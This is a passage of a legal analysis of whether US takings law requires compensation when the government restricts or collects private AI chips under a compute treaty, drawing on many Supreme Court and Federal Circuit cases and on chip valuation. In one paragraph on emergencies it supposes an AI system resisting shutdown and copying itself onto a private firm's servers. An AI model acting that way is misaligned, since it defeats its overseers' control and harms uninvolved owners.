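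In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), a Georgia man had lawfully stocked liquor at home for his own use before the state made possession a crime. A sheriff then seized the liquor for destruction, and the Supreme Court allowed this without compensation. It reasoned that a state may deny liquor to people who would drink it harmlessly in order to keep it from people who wouldn't. The argument for covering the 64-chip owner rests almost entirely on the same reasoning. But courts have since become much stricter about physical appropriation, most clearly in *Horne*.

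*Lucas*, the beachfront case, limits how far a state can rely on harm prevention. Justice Scalia pointed out that a legislature can describe almost any rule as preventing a harm or as providing a benefit, so courts can't use that description to decide who pays. The exception to the total-loss rule therefore covers only uses that older property or nuisance law already forbade. Scalia's example was a nuclear plant found to sit on an earthquake fault. The government could order its removal without compensating the owner, even though removal would destroy the land's only productive use.

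The nuclear plant example helps the government, as does Scalia's remark that new knowledge can make a once-permissible use unlawful. Courts applying nuisance law would still consider how serious the harm is, how valuable the activity is, how easily someone could avoid the harm, and whether many other people have long done the same thing without anyone treating it as a nuisance. Thousands of organizations run H100s in ordinary buildings, and no neighbor has had grounds to sue over what the chips might compute.

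*Lucas*'s total-loss rule probably covers only land, but in *Cedar Point*, the case about union organizers on farms, the Court recognized an exception for physical takings similar to the one in *Lucas*. The form of a chip order therefore affects what the government has to prove. If the order only restricts use, evidence of a general public risk counts in the government's favor under the *Penn Central* test. If the order collects the chips, the government probably has to show that older law never let the owner keep them.

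### Healthy turkeys and suspect eggs

The Federal Circuit has weighed harm prevention in two disputes over poultry and reached opposite results.

*Yancey v. United States* (1990) arose from a Department of Agriculture quarantine of parts of Virginia to contain avian influenza. The Yanceys kept about 3,300 breeding turkeys there and sold hatching eggs to customers in other states. Tests found no disease in their flock, but the quarantine barred them from shipping birds or eggs across state lines, and they learned about it from a newspaper the day before it began. Keeping the birds cost up to $1,800 a week, so the Yanceys sold them for meat. The department refused to pay its usual compensation because the turkeys were healthy. Judge Muecke asked why the Yanceys should bear the loss when their turkeys weren't diseased, and the court held that the Constitution required the government to compensate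 them.

The danger to people was much greater in *Rose Acre Farms, Inc. v. United States* (Michel, 2009). In 1990, investigators traced salmonella outbreaks to three of an egg company's farms. More than 400 people had fallen ill, according to *Uneasy over eggs*, an account of the litigation. For 25 months, the company could sell eggs from the affected hen houses only to plants that pasteurized them for products such as cake mix. A trial judge awarded the company about $5.4 million plus interest and costs, but the Federal Circuit reversed the award.

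| | Yancey | Rose Acre |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of value | 77% ($91,616 to $20,887) | About 10% |
| Evidence about this owner's property | Tests found no disease | Investigators traced outbreaks to the farms, which then tested positive |
| Danger to people | Little | Serious illness, possibly death |
| Other uses during the restriction | Only slaughter, at a heavy loss | Sale for pasteurizing |
| Payment owed | Yes | No |

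The cases differed in both the size of the loss and the danger to people, and Michel warned against treating any single number as decisive. He wrote that governments have the most freedom to act without paying when they make public health rules, but he declined to hold that calling food dangerous lets the government seize it without any possible liability. Muecke had likewise written that a proper use of regulatory power can still be a taking.

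Salmonella regulation changed because scientists learned that an infected hen could pass the bacteria into an intact egg. The court agreed that Rose Acre could not have expected rules based on that discovery, but the company still lost. Chip owners can expect the same result if new research shows that some kinds of training are more dangerous than anyone knew in 2024. The discovery would support their argument that they could not have expected the new rules, but it would give more support to the government's argument about the character of its action.

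Rose Acre also complained that officials could have tested individual eggs instead of restricting whole houses. Michel answered that a takings court does not ask whether the government chose an effective rule or could have chosen a milder one. Owners can raise some of those objections under due process or administrative law, but if they won, the court would strike down the rule rather than award compensation. An owner who thinks a threshold of 16 H100s is badly chosen should therefore not expect to change it through a takings claim.

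Rose Acre's expert calculated that the restrictions had cost the three farms 219 percent of their profit, but the court measured the loss mainly by the eggs' market value, which had barely fallen. A small cloud company with thin margins could likewise have a weak claim if an inference-only rule cut the value of its chips by a fifth, even if the rule wiped out its entire profit.

If the government orders the 64-chip owner to surrender its chips, the owner resembles the Yanceys, because it would lose them all without any sign that it had misused them. If it may keep running trained models, it is closer to Rose Acre. Another Federal Circuit decision, *Maritrans v. United States* (2003), further weakens the owner's case for compensation under limits on use. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Congress required owners of single-hulled oil tankers to rebuild them or retire them in stages. The court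 required no payment for a 13 percent loss in value, and the law applied to ships whether or not they had spilled oil. A rule for all large clusters would be a similar precaution.

### Depots, mines and whiskey

As Japanese forces closed on Manila in December 1941, the U.S. Army told several oil companies that it was requisitioning their storage depots. Its engineers blew up the depots on New Year's Eve as enemy troops entered the city. The government later paid for the fuel and vehicles that the army had used or destroyed, but not for the depots. Chief Justice Vinson (1952) held in *United States v. Caltex (Philippines), Inc.* that it did not have to. He reasoned that the depots had become a potential weapon for the invader and that the army had destroyed them without using them. Justices Douglas and Black dissented. They thought the public should pay because the depots weren't a nuisance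 and the army had destroyed them to help win the war.

The closest chip case to *Caltex* would be soldiers destroying an American company's servers abroad to keep them from an approaching enemy army. A fear that China might one day steal chips from an office in Ohio is very different. An agency that collected chips for its own research could not rely on *Caltex* at all, because it would be using the chips rather than destroying them.

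The Court treated two wartime orders to mine owners very differently. In May 1943, the government took over most of the nation's coal mines to prevent a strike. According to the opinion on FindLaw, managers had to run the mines as government agents, fly the American flag and post signs reading "United States Property!" In *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951), all nine justices agreed that this was a taking, even though the mine's managers stayed in charge. The justices disagreed about how much the government owed. The mine had lost about $36,000 under federal control, but the company recovered only $2,241, mainly the cost of a wage increase the government had imposed.

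In October 1942, the War Production Board ordered gold mines to stop operating within 60 days because it wanted their workers to move to copper mines and their machinery to go to more useful industries. The order, which FindLaw reproduces, exempted small mines. Owners soon also had to file an itemized list of certain equipment and get permission to sell it, much as a chip register might require. The board lifted the order in June 1945.

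In *Central Eureka*, the Supreme Court found no taking because the government had not occupied or used the gold mines. It added that temporary economic restrictions are "insignificant" compared with the lives and freedom that people lose in war without compensation. Justice Harlan, dissenting, thought that closing the mines had the same practical effect as temporarily seizing them.

A government could therefore reduce its liability by ordering private data centers to stop training instead of sending officials to run them. However, *Central Eureka* supports this less than it first appears to. The opinion relies heavily on the war, and the order was temporary. Gold left in the ground in 1942 was also still there in 1945, whereas a chip would lose part of its working life during a shutdown.

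In *Hamilton v. Kentucky Distilleries* (1919), the Supreme Court considered the time owners had to sell their stock and found that a wartime liquor ban was not a taking. Congress had passed the War-Time Prohibition Act in November 1918, ten days after the armistice, banning sales of distilled spirits for drinking from the following July. The Court noted that owners had seven months and nine days to sell freely. After that, they could still export their stock or sell it for other purposes. The Court ruled against the distillers despite their complaint that some of their whiskey was too young to sell well.

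The Court was harsher in *Ruppert v. Caffey* (1920). A New York brewer was making beer with 2.75 percent alcohol, which both sides accepted was not intoxicating. In October 1919, Congress banned it with immediate effect, partly because weak beer made it harder to enforce the ban on strong beer. The brewer pointed out that it had no grace period, while the distillers had been given seven months. The Court upheld the ban by five votes to four without requiring compensation, and left it to Congress to weigh the hardship of a sudden start.

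The government can cite *Ruppert* to defend a rule that covers harmless clusters because inspectors can't easily tell them from dangerous ones. Notice still helps the government, but its length matters less than who is allowed to buy. The draft treaty gives 120 days, a little over half of what the distillers got, and the distillers also had foreign customers. If every country that could use H100s joined the treaty, chip owners could have a year to sell and still find few buyers.

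### Police raids and the meaning of an emergency

Public necessity is in dispute in court cases over police damage to innocent people's buildings. In July 2020, an armed man who had kidnapped a teenage girl hid in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas. He let the girl go but refused to surrender. Police fired dozens of tear gas grenades into the house, blew open its doors and drove an armored vehicle through the fence, causing about $50,000 in damage. Baker's insurer would not cover damage caused by the police, and the city refused to pay. A jury awarded her nearly $60,000.

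The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, reversed. It rejected the city's claim that police action can never be a taking, but held that no payment is due when officers must damage property in an active emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In a separate statement in *Baker v. City of McKinney*, Justice Sotomayor (2024), joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the question was serious and still open. The Court's older cases involved property that would have been lost anyway, such as a building in the path of a fire or the Manila depots. Destroying Baker's house, she wrote, was "necessary, but not inevitable."

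A later ruling favors governments. In August 2022, a fugitive barricaded himself in Carlos Pena's print shop in Los Angeles, and a police SWAT team wrecked it with tear gas canisters. In November 2025, Judge Bennett wrote for a Ninth Circuit panel in *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* that Pena was not entitled to compensation, because the founding generation did not expect payment for reasonable and necessary destruction of this kind. According to Bond Case Briefs' *Pena v. City of Los Angeles* (2025), the panel reasoned that the city had to act because a hostile force outside its control had seized the shop. The Institute for Justice (2025), which represents Pena, said it would ask the full court to rehear the case, and the court refused in January 2026.

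Pena then petitioned the Supreme Court, and the docket for *Carlos Pena v. City of Los Angeles, California* (2026) shows that the justices were due to consider the petition on September 28. Law360's *Justices Decline To Consider Police Raid Takings Circuit Split* reports that the Court declined to hear two cases on whether the police power is exempt from the Takings Clause. In late October, Reason's *Police destroyed their homes and businesses* (2026) described the question as still unanswered.

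The Federal Circuit's position matters most for a federal chip order, and its cases are hard to reconcile. Sotomayor lists it among the courts that have exempted the government from paying for property it keeps or damages under a power other than eminent domain. She cites *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), in which prosecutors held an innocent distributor's drugs as evidence against someone else until the drugs expired. In *Acadia Technology v. United States* (2006), customs officers seized an importer's computer fans on suspicion of counterfeit safety marks, and the fans lost much of their value before the dispute ended. The court required no payment in either case.

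A broad reading of those decisions would let the government collect chips under a safety statute without owing compensation. That reading conflicts with *Yancey*, where the quarantine was plainly a use of the police power, and it would have left the court in *Rose Acre* with nothing to weigh. A narrower reading, limited to law enforcement seizures of particular goods, fits all four cases better, though a government lawyer would certainly argue for the broad one.

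A program that officials have planned for months and intend to keep permanently should not count as an emergency. The Fifth Circuit's test requires an active emergency and imminent harm. The Scher draft allows two years to find small clusters, which would make it hard for a government to call each one an imminent danger. Unlike the house in the fire's path, the chips are also not about to be lost anyway.

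Governments are usually excused from paying for property destroyed to stop a fire because fear of liability could make officials hesitate, and that reason is also much weaker here. In a footnote, Vinson retells how London's Lord Mayor supposedly let half the city burn in 1666 because he feared liability for pulling down forty wooden houses. Officials facing a fire have only minutes to act, whereas Congress can set aside money for a chip program in the statute that creates it, and no official would have to pay personally. A large bill might still make Congress hesitate, and *Maritrans* counted that kind of worry in the government's favor, but this concern about public budgets applies to almost any expensive law.

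A real emergency could still arise during such a program. Suppose an AI system that is resisting shutdown has copied itself onto the 64-chip owner's servers, and officials destroy the servers to stop it. The owner would be in much the same position as Pena, because something hostile was inside its property through no fault of its own. Under the *Baker* and *Pena* rulings, it would probably receive no compensation. The emergency would not excuse the government from paying other owners whose servers it collected the next month as a precaution.

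Congress could also declare an emergency by statute, and courts would give the declaration considerable weight, especially on national security. But in *Chastleton v. Sinclair* (1924), a dispute over emergency rent control in Washington, D.C., the Supreme Court said that a law dependent on an emergency can lose its force when the emergency ends, and that judges may examine the facts themselves.

### Forfeiture and smuggled chips

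Tina Bennis owned a car jointly with her husband, who used it to meet a prostitute. Michigan courts declared the car a nuisance and ordered its forfeiture, although she had not known what her husband was doing. In *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the order 5–4 and ruled that Michigan did not have to compensate her for her share.

Forfeiture requires an offense, and the 64-chip owner committed none when it bought its chips. Congress could not make the 2024 purchase a crime afterward, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws. It could make keeping the chips a crime from some future date, as Georgia did with liquor. But if that were enough to avoid compensation, Congress could avoid paying for any property it wanted surrendered by banning possession and adding a forfeiture clause. A court following *Horne* should reject this approach, since the raisin growers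 also faced heavy penalties for keeping what the government had demanded.

Smuggled chips are different because the dealer broke the law before the government took them. If a dealer lies about the buyer and tries to send H100s to China without a license, the government can seize them under laws that existed when the dealer bought them. The dealer never had a right to use the chips that way, so the government owes no compensation.

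A later buyer who knew nothing of the offense is a difficult case. Suppose the dealer sells eight of the chips to an engineering firm in Ohio, which pays the market price and receives ordinary paperwork. Under many forfeiture laws, the government's claim dates from the offense, so the government may already have had a claim to the chips when the firm bought them. *Bennis* suggests that the Constitution gives the firm little protection.

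Congress has given innocent owners more protection than the Constitution requires. A 2000 reform act protects a buyer who paid for property without knowing, or having reason to believe, that it was subject to forfeiture. But that defense does not apply to forfeitures under the customs laws or the 1917 act that officials use to seize illegal exports, which are the laws most likely to cover smuggled chips. It also does not apply to goods that are illegal to possess. If a new statute banned possession of unregistered chips, even a buyer who had checked the seller carefully might lose them.

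Most owners can protect themselves in practice by keeping records that show they bought their chips legitimately. A firm that can trace its 64 chips to an authorized seller can show that forfeiture does not apply to it. To be fair, an agency could pay innocent later buyers the same amount as other owners and recover the money from the smugglers, though it would need to watch for buyers who deliberately avoided asking where the chips came from.

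### Are large clusters like diseased trees?

Any harm-prevention defense depends on the factual claim that large unmonitored clusters endanger the public. A single H100 is not dangerous by itself. The chips become a concern, if at all, when someone connects many of them and uses them for particular kinds of training.

The cedars in *Miller* are a better comparison for AI chips than they may seem. Like a chip, a cedar was harmless by itself and became a problem only because there were orchards nearby. Its owner could enjoy it for decades while a neighbor bore all of the damage. Similarly, a firm that trains a dangerous system may suffer no more than anyone else. If the worst harm is as bad as the draft's supporters fear, the government can't reasonably wait for the first case before acting, and the Court in *Miller* did not require Virginia to wait until each cedar had ruined an orchard.

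But a chip, unlike a cedar that spreads rust without any human decision, runs only what a person, or a system a person has started, tells it to run. American law usually deals with that sort of risk by punishing misuse or licensing the activity, not by confiscating everyone's equipment. Virginia also had a fungus that its entomologist could identify, a known way for it to spread, and apple growers who would lose their crops, whereas an inspector looking at 64 idle H100s would find nothing comparable.

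The figures weaken both sides' arguments. The firm's 64 chips could reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations in about six months, but they would need about 50 years to reach 10^26, the level at which California's SB 53 starts to treat a model as a frontier model. The firm therefore seems to pose little danger today. If better algorithms bring a threefold gain each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after four years the firm could match the capability of today's 10^26 run in about seven months. Its chips would be old by then, though many might still work. The case for calling an unmonitored cluster a nuisance would be much stronger at about 6,400 H100s, the number needed to do 10^26 operations in six months today.

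In the salmonella case, officials could show illnesses, a trail back to particular farms, positive tests at those farms and a scientific explanation of how the disease spread. A chip agency would want evidence as close to that as it could get:

- experiments, ideally by people outside the agency, showing that systems trained at a stated scale can do serious damage
- a known attempt at secret training, traced to a cluster like the ones the rule covers
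- calculations linking the threshold to the danger, including how quickly small clusters could be combined
- an account of why inspections or limits on networking would not be enough

The last item would matter most if the agency wanted to take the chips. The Federal Circuit considers how easily someone could prevent the harm, though it won't choose between rival policies. If seals and inspections can keep a cluster safe, it looks more like a boiler that needs a certificate than a diseased tree. Scher and colleagues' plan gives owners some help here, because it would keep most chips running under supervision.

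What the government did with the chips afterward would also be evidence. Virginia didn't keep the cedars for its own use. If an agency called a firm's servers too dangerous to own and then let its own researchers use them, it could perhaps argue that supervision had removed the danger. The firm would answer that the agency could have supervised the chips where they were, and that it had wanted the computing power and should pay for it.

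## Who can claim, in which court, and how much

An owner who overcomes all the government's defenses still has to show that it is entitled to sue, file in the right court and prove what the chips were worth. The 64-chip owner might receive from well under $1 million to a little over $2 million, probably years later, and almost certainly nothing for the business it built on the chips.

### Owners, lenders and customers

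Several parties may have a stake in the same server, because the firm that runs it might have leased it, borrowed against it, or sold time on it to customers. Courts generally value the property as a whole and then divide the compensation among those who hold property rights in it.

A lender with a lien on the chips holds such a right. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Armstrong et al. v. United States* (1960), unpaid suppliers held liens on the Navy's boat hulls. The government held a senior lien for the roughly $141,000 it had advanced the shipbuilder, so it argued that the suppliers' liens were worthless. The Court pointed out that the builder had spent some $198,000 on the boats, so a sale might have left something over, and the suppliers had a right to it.

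Suppose the 64-chip owner still owes a bank $900,000, secured by the servers. If a court values the servers at $1.4 million, the bank collects first and the firm keeps $500,000. If it values them at $800,000, the bank takes all of it and the firm still owes $100,000 for machines it no longer has. A bank whose collateral loses value under a ban on training has a much weaker claim, because *Armstrong* concerned liens that the government had made worthless by acquiring the boats.

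A lease is property too, and it can be valuable when rents have risen. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, one-year H100 contracts fell to a low of $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025. By October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, so a firm that had leased 64 identified chips for two years at the $1.70 price would have been saving about $1.04 an hour on each. If an agency took the chips then, the last year of the lease would be worth roughly $580,000 to the firm, and the owner would get the rest of the chips' value.

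Cloud customers usually have no such claim, because they hold a promise of computing time rather than a right to particular machines. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. The government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output for 1918 and told it not to fill the order. Omnia said it lost $990,000 but recovered nothing. The Court agreed that the contract was property but held that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. Justice Sutherland wrote that "frustration and appropriation are essentially different things," and he worried about how many contracts the government would otherwise have to pay for in wartime.

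The result changes if the government takes over the customer's contract. In *Brooks-Scanlon v. United States* (1924), officials took an unfinished ship, along with the benefit of the buyer's payments, plans and low contract price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had taken the buyer's place under the contract and owed compensation for it. So a hospital that has reserved a year of H100 time gets nothing if an agency takes away the cloud company's servers, but it may have a claim if the agency keeps them running and uses the hospital's reservation at the hospital's price. Contracts that give a customer sole use of a specific server fall somewhere between a lease and a service, and their wording could decide who gets paid.

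Foreign owners have the same constitutional right to compensation as Americans unless they are wartime enemies. In 1917, the U.S. government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships. It valued them at about $1.4 million, while the company claimed $4 million. By the time the company sued, the United States did not recognize the government in Moscow. In *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931), the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither this nor Russia's treatment of American property affected the company's right to compensation. In *Silesian-American Corp. v. Clark* (1947), the Court confirmed that friendly foreigners keep this right when officials take their property under the Trading with the Enemy Act.

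Getting into court is harder, because the U.S. Code's *Aliens' privilege to sue* (2019) lets foreigners use the main court for these claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government. *Ferreiro v. United States* traces the rule to 1868. The Russian company was exempt only because the Court read the 1917 requisition statute as giving a separate right to sue. Most foreign companies would avoid the problem by owning their American servers through an American subsidiary, and some would also have a claim in investment arbitration.

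### Suing the United States

The Takings Clause provides no procedure for collecting compensation, so owners sue under the Tucker Act of 1887. They can file in what is now the Court of Federal Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. A companion provision also lets federal district courts hear claims of up to $10,000. An owner has six years from the taking to file. In *John R. Sand & Gravel v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce that limit even if the government waives it.

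Another statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the owner has a suit over substantially the same facts pending elsewhere, and the Supreme Court read it strictly in *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011). A firm that asks a district court to block a chip order may therefore have to finish that case before it can sue for compensation, and the six-year filing period keeps running in the meantime.

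An owner can get compensation only if the official's act was "authorized." An agency might stretch an old statute to collect chips, lose in court, and then argue that the government owes nothing because the agency had no power to act. The government made this argument when landlords sued for compensation over a pandemic ban on evictions for unpaid rent. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed the ban in September 2020, and the Supreme Court let it lapse in August 2021 because the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers.

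In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected the government's argument by two votes to one. Judge Prost wrote that an unlawful act can still be authorized if officials acted within the normal scope of their duties and in a good-faith attempt to carry out a statute, and Congress had not expressly forbidden the act. She contrasted this with cases in which an agency occupied a building's basement after Congress had fixed the rent it would pay, and an army general seized property when Congress had given that power only to the Secretary of War. Judge Dyk, dissenting, thought that landlords hurt by an unauthorized order could ask a court to stop it but could not ask for money. He warned that compensation could exceed $50 billion.

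*DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025) reported that the full court refused to rehear the case in June 2025 by seven votes to three, and that the government let its deadline for going to the Supreme Court pass that November. Settlement talks followed. *Landlords who were barred from evicting tenants during COVID are in settlement* (Casey, 2026) reported that the landlords hoped for as much as $1.5 billion. By September 2026 there were 2,633 claims. The landlords had sought $26 billion in their complaints, but one of their lawyers told Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, that he expected about $1 billion.

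*Darby* makes it hard for the government to avoid paying for a chip order by arguing that the order was unauthorized. If the Commerce Department regulated domestic chips in good faith under another statute, the disclaimer in Huizenga's version of the Chip Security Act probably wouldn't count as an express prohibition. A provision that "no agency may acquire privately owned chips without an appropriation" probably would. It would protect the Treasury from compensation claims and leave owners to seek an injunction.

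### Why a court would seldom stop the scheme

Most owners would rather keep their chips than spend years suing for compensation, but the Takings Clause allows the government to take property first and pay later. The Supreme Court held in *Monsanto* that courts should not block a federal program as an uncompensated taking when the owner can bring a Tucker Act claim afterward.

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952) is the best-known case in which the Court stopped a seizure instead of leaving the owners to claim compensation later. President Truman had seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court upheld an injunction because he had no power to seize them. As Prost recounts in *Darby*, the justices doubted that the companies could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and thought their losses might be impossible to measure. Chip owners would find it hard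 to make either argument now, because *Darby* has removed much of the doubt about unlawful seizures and H100s have a market price.

Owners can still get an order blocked for other reasons, such as an agency exceeding its statute or skipping a required procedure. The eviction ban ended because the agency had exceeded its statute. An owner can also refuse to comply and argue in its defense that the order is a taking, as the Hornes did with their raisins, but it risks the full penalty if it loses.

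Landlords who lost rent in 2020 were still negotiating compensation six years later, and a firm that gave up its chips in 2027 might wait just as long. Courts add interest from the date of the taking, which makes up for some of the delay but won't keep a start-up in business while it waits. The 1917 shipping statute partly addressed this problem by giving an owner who disputed the government's figure 75 percent of it at once and letting the owner sue for more.

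### Claims against states and cities

Owners used to have to seek compensation in state court before they could bring a federal claim. The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019). A Pennsylvania township had ordered cemeteries opened to the public during the day, and officials found old grave markers on Rose Mary Knick's farm. The Court held, five to four, that a local government violates the Takings Clause as soon as it takes property without paying, so the owner may go straight to federal court. A firm whose city confiscated its servers could do the same.

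States are harder to sue because they are generally immune in federal court and the civil rights statute Knick used doesn't apply to them. In *DeVillier v. Texas* (2024), farmers whose land flooded behind a highway barrier asked the Supreme Court to hold that the Takings Clause itself lets owners sue a state. The Court didn't decide the question because Texas law already gave them a way to seek compensation. Most states provide a similar way, so a chip owner would usually have to sue a state in its own courts and under its own deadlines, which may be much shorter than six years.

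The outcome could also depend on which court hears the claim. Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Won't Be Taking on This Takings Case* describes a conflict between *Darby*, which treated the eviction ban as a physical taking, and a Ninth Circuit decision that went the other way on a local ban. Law360's *Wash. Landlords' COVID-19 Eviction Moratorium Suit Tossed* reports that in August 2026 a Seattle judge dismissed another suit over state and city bans. *Darby* binds the court that hears claims against the United States, but not courts in Seattle or San Francisco.

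### Market value and what it leaves out

Fair market value is the cash price that a willing buyer would pay a willing seller when neither has to make the deal. It is often less than the owner needs to replace what it lost. In *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979), the government took three summer camps from a church and valued them at $485,400. Replacements would have cost about $5.8 million, largely because they had to meet rules from which the old camps were exempt. The Supreme Court required the government to pay only market value. A firm that loses two-year-old H100s would likewise receive their market value at that age, even if it can buy only new chips and has to wait for them. GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) puts that wait at six to twelve months.

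Compensation normally excludes lost profits and goodwill. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the government took a family's land and owed nothing for the business that failed as a result. Under this rule, if the imaging start-up loses a $3 million hospital contract along with its servers, the government owes it nothing for the contract. The usual justification is that the government took only the equipment and left the owner free to carry on the business elsewhere. This is persuasive when the owner can buy replacements, but much less so if a national program is collecting everybody's chips at once.

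Courts treat temporary takings more generously. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the Army took over part of a Chicago warehouse for about a year, though General Motors' lease ran for several more. The Court held that the price should be what a short-term occupier would pay a long-term tenant to move out, and that moving costs could count as evidence of that price. It still allowed nothing for lost business. The Court went further in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), where the Army ran an Omaha laundry for more than three years and the company had no other way to serve its customers. The Court held, by five votes to four, that the company could be compensated for the lost value of its customer routes, because the Army had in effect taken a going business and kept the owner from using it.

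A small cloud company could rely on *Kimball* if an agency ran its data center for two years and then gave it back. Even without compensation for goodwill, six months' use of 64 H100s at $2.74 an hour each comes to about $768,000, or roughly $540,000 after deducting $0.80 an hour each for power and hosting. At that rate, a government that expected to keep the chips for much more than a year might find it cheaper to buy them.

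The owner also can't claim a share of what the government gains. Washington State required lawyers to pool small client deposits that could not earn net interest on their own, and spent the pooled interest on legal aid. In *Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003), the Supreme Court assumed that taking the interest could require compensation but held 5–4 that none was due, because the clients would have earned nothing. If an agency combined thousands of small clusters into one very valuable research machine, each owner would still receive only its own cluster's market value.

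### Prices that the program itself has moved

A chip program would change chip prices before officials had collected any chips, and courts try to exclude such changes when they set compensation. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), land in California became more valuable after Congress authorized a water project that would need it. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay for the increase, because the land had probably been within the project from the start. The owners also had to return the part of their advance that exceeded the final award.

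*United States v. Cors* (1949) applied similar reasoning to goods. The government requisitioned a steam tug in 1942, when its own wartime demand had made tugs scarce, and offered the owner $9,000. The Court of Claims awarded $15,500. The Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that the owner could not collect the part of the price that the government's special need had created. So if a treaty stopped production of new chips and H100s doubled in price as a result, an owner whose chips the agency collected under the same treaty should not expect to be paid the doubled price.

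The principle also protects owners. In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Court said that the government may not benefit from a fall in value that its own project has caused. Disputes are likely over programs with two steps. Suppose Congress bans training in January, which cuts the price of an H100 by a fifth, and orders owners to hand over their chips in September. The government would say that the ban was a lawful restriction on use and that it owes only the reduced price. The owner would answer that both steps belonged to one plan. A court would look for evidence of such a plan, and a single statute or treaty containing both steps would be strong evidence.

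### Official prices for pepper and gold

The government has sometimes paid a price it had set itself. In 1944, the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 pounds of pepper from a trading company. Wartime price controls capped pepper at 6.63 cents a pound. The company wanted 22 cents, arguing that it could have held the pepper until controls ended, and the Court of Claims awarded 15 cents. In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), the Supreme Court held that the ceiling price was enough, because the ceiling applied to every seller and nobody could legally have paid more. The Court left open the possibility of a higher award for owners who could show a special hardship.

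Gold is a closer parallel to a national chip surrender. In April 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered people to deliver most gold coins, bullion and gold certificates to the banking system by May 1. Violators faced up to ten years in prison. The order exempted small holdings, rare coins and gold for industrial use. Owners received the official price of $20.67 an ounce. In January 1934, the government raised the price to $35, so those who had obeyed missed a gain of 69 percent.

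F. Eugene Nortz surrendered gold certificates with a face value of $106,300 for the same amount in paper money. He sued for about $64,000 more, based on the price of gold abroad. In *Nortz v. United States* (1935), five of the nine justices held that he had suffered no real loss. Even if the Treasury had given him gold coins for his certificates, he would have had to surrender the coins too, and he could not lawfully have exported them or sold them at the foreign price.

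The government probably couldn't cap compensation by banning private dealing in AI chips, announcing an official price of $5,000 and citing *Nortz*. That decision rested on Congress's unusually broad power over money, and the $20.67 price was a century old, not set for the surrender. The pepper ceiling applied to an entire market, but a price that applied only to people giving up their chips would be the government's own valuation. The Supreme Court held in *Monongahela Navigation Co. v. United States* (1893) that courts, not Congress, decide what compensation is just. A ceiling on all chip sales, adopted beforehand to control prices in a shortage, would stand a better chance.

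### How fast AI chips lose value

In late 2025, the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. The companies were using about five to six years, but Burry thought two to three was more realistic. He estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Nvidia replied that its older chips were still heavily used and profitable. Amazon had already shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta had lengthened its estimate to five and a half.

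Resale prices for the generation before the H100 support Burry. Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026) reports that A100s that cost $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023 were reselling for $2,800 to $4,500 by April 2026, a loss of 55 to 81 percent in about three years. The company works in the secondary market and doesn't publish individual sales, so the figures are only a rough guide.

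H100 rents, however, have risen. SemiAnalysis found that one-year contracts had climbed from their low of $1.70 an hour to $2.35 by March 2026, because AI companies could not get enough newer chips. An index from the trading platform Ornn rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in one month, according to 정's Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), which contrasted the rise with Burry's prediction. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows that H100 rents were still rising in the last week of November.

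Both sets of figures could be right. A shortage can make an aging chip earn more this year without making it last longer, and the H100's rental price could fall sharply once newer chips become plentiful. A court wouldn't have to settle the accounting dispute, because compensation would depend on what buyers were paying on the day of the taking. In late 2026, the shortage would raise that amount.

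### What 64 H100s are worth

If the firm bought its chips in December 2024 for $31,000 each and the government takes them in December 2026, each side's lawyers could choose among several measures of compensation.

| Measure | Assumption | 64 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $31,000 each | $1.98 million |
| Book value, six-year life | Two equal years of depreciation | $1.32 million |
| Book value, three-year life | Two equal years of depreciation | $0.66 million |
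| Current listings | $25,000 to $35,000 each | $1.6 to $2.24 million |
| Resale, if H100s had fallen as far as A100s | 19% to 45% of the purchase price | $0.37 to $0.89 million |
| Discounted rental income | Three more years of work | $1.25 million |

A court would give little weight to a purchase price from two years ago, because the market is so volatile. Book value is worse evidence, because it depends on how quickly the firm chose to depreciate the chips. If the firm wrote them down quickly to reduce its taxes, the government will probably bring that up, but the market price counts for more.

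The listings, checked in July, come from Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). They are asking prices for a single card, and a used chip without a warranty would presumably sell for less. The best evidence would be completed sales of similar used chips, which have been hard to find. They may become easier to find because Compute Exchange opened a resale market for H100s and A100s in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

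Rental income is relevant as well. Courts exclude the profits of the owner's business, but the rent that the property itself would bring is evidence of what a buyer would pay for it. The calculation adds up each remaining year's net income, reduced because money received later is worth less:

value = sum over each year *t* of (rent received − running costs) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^*t*

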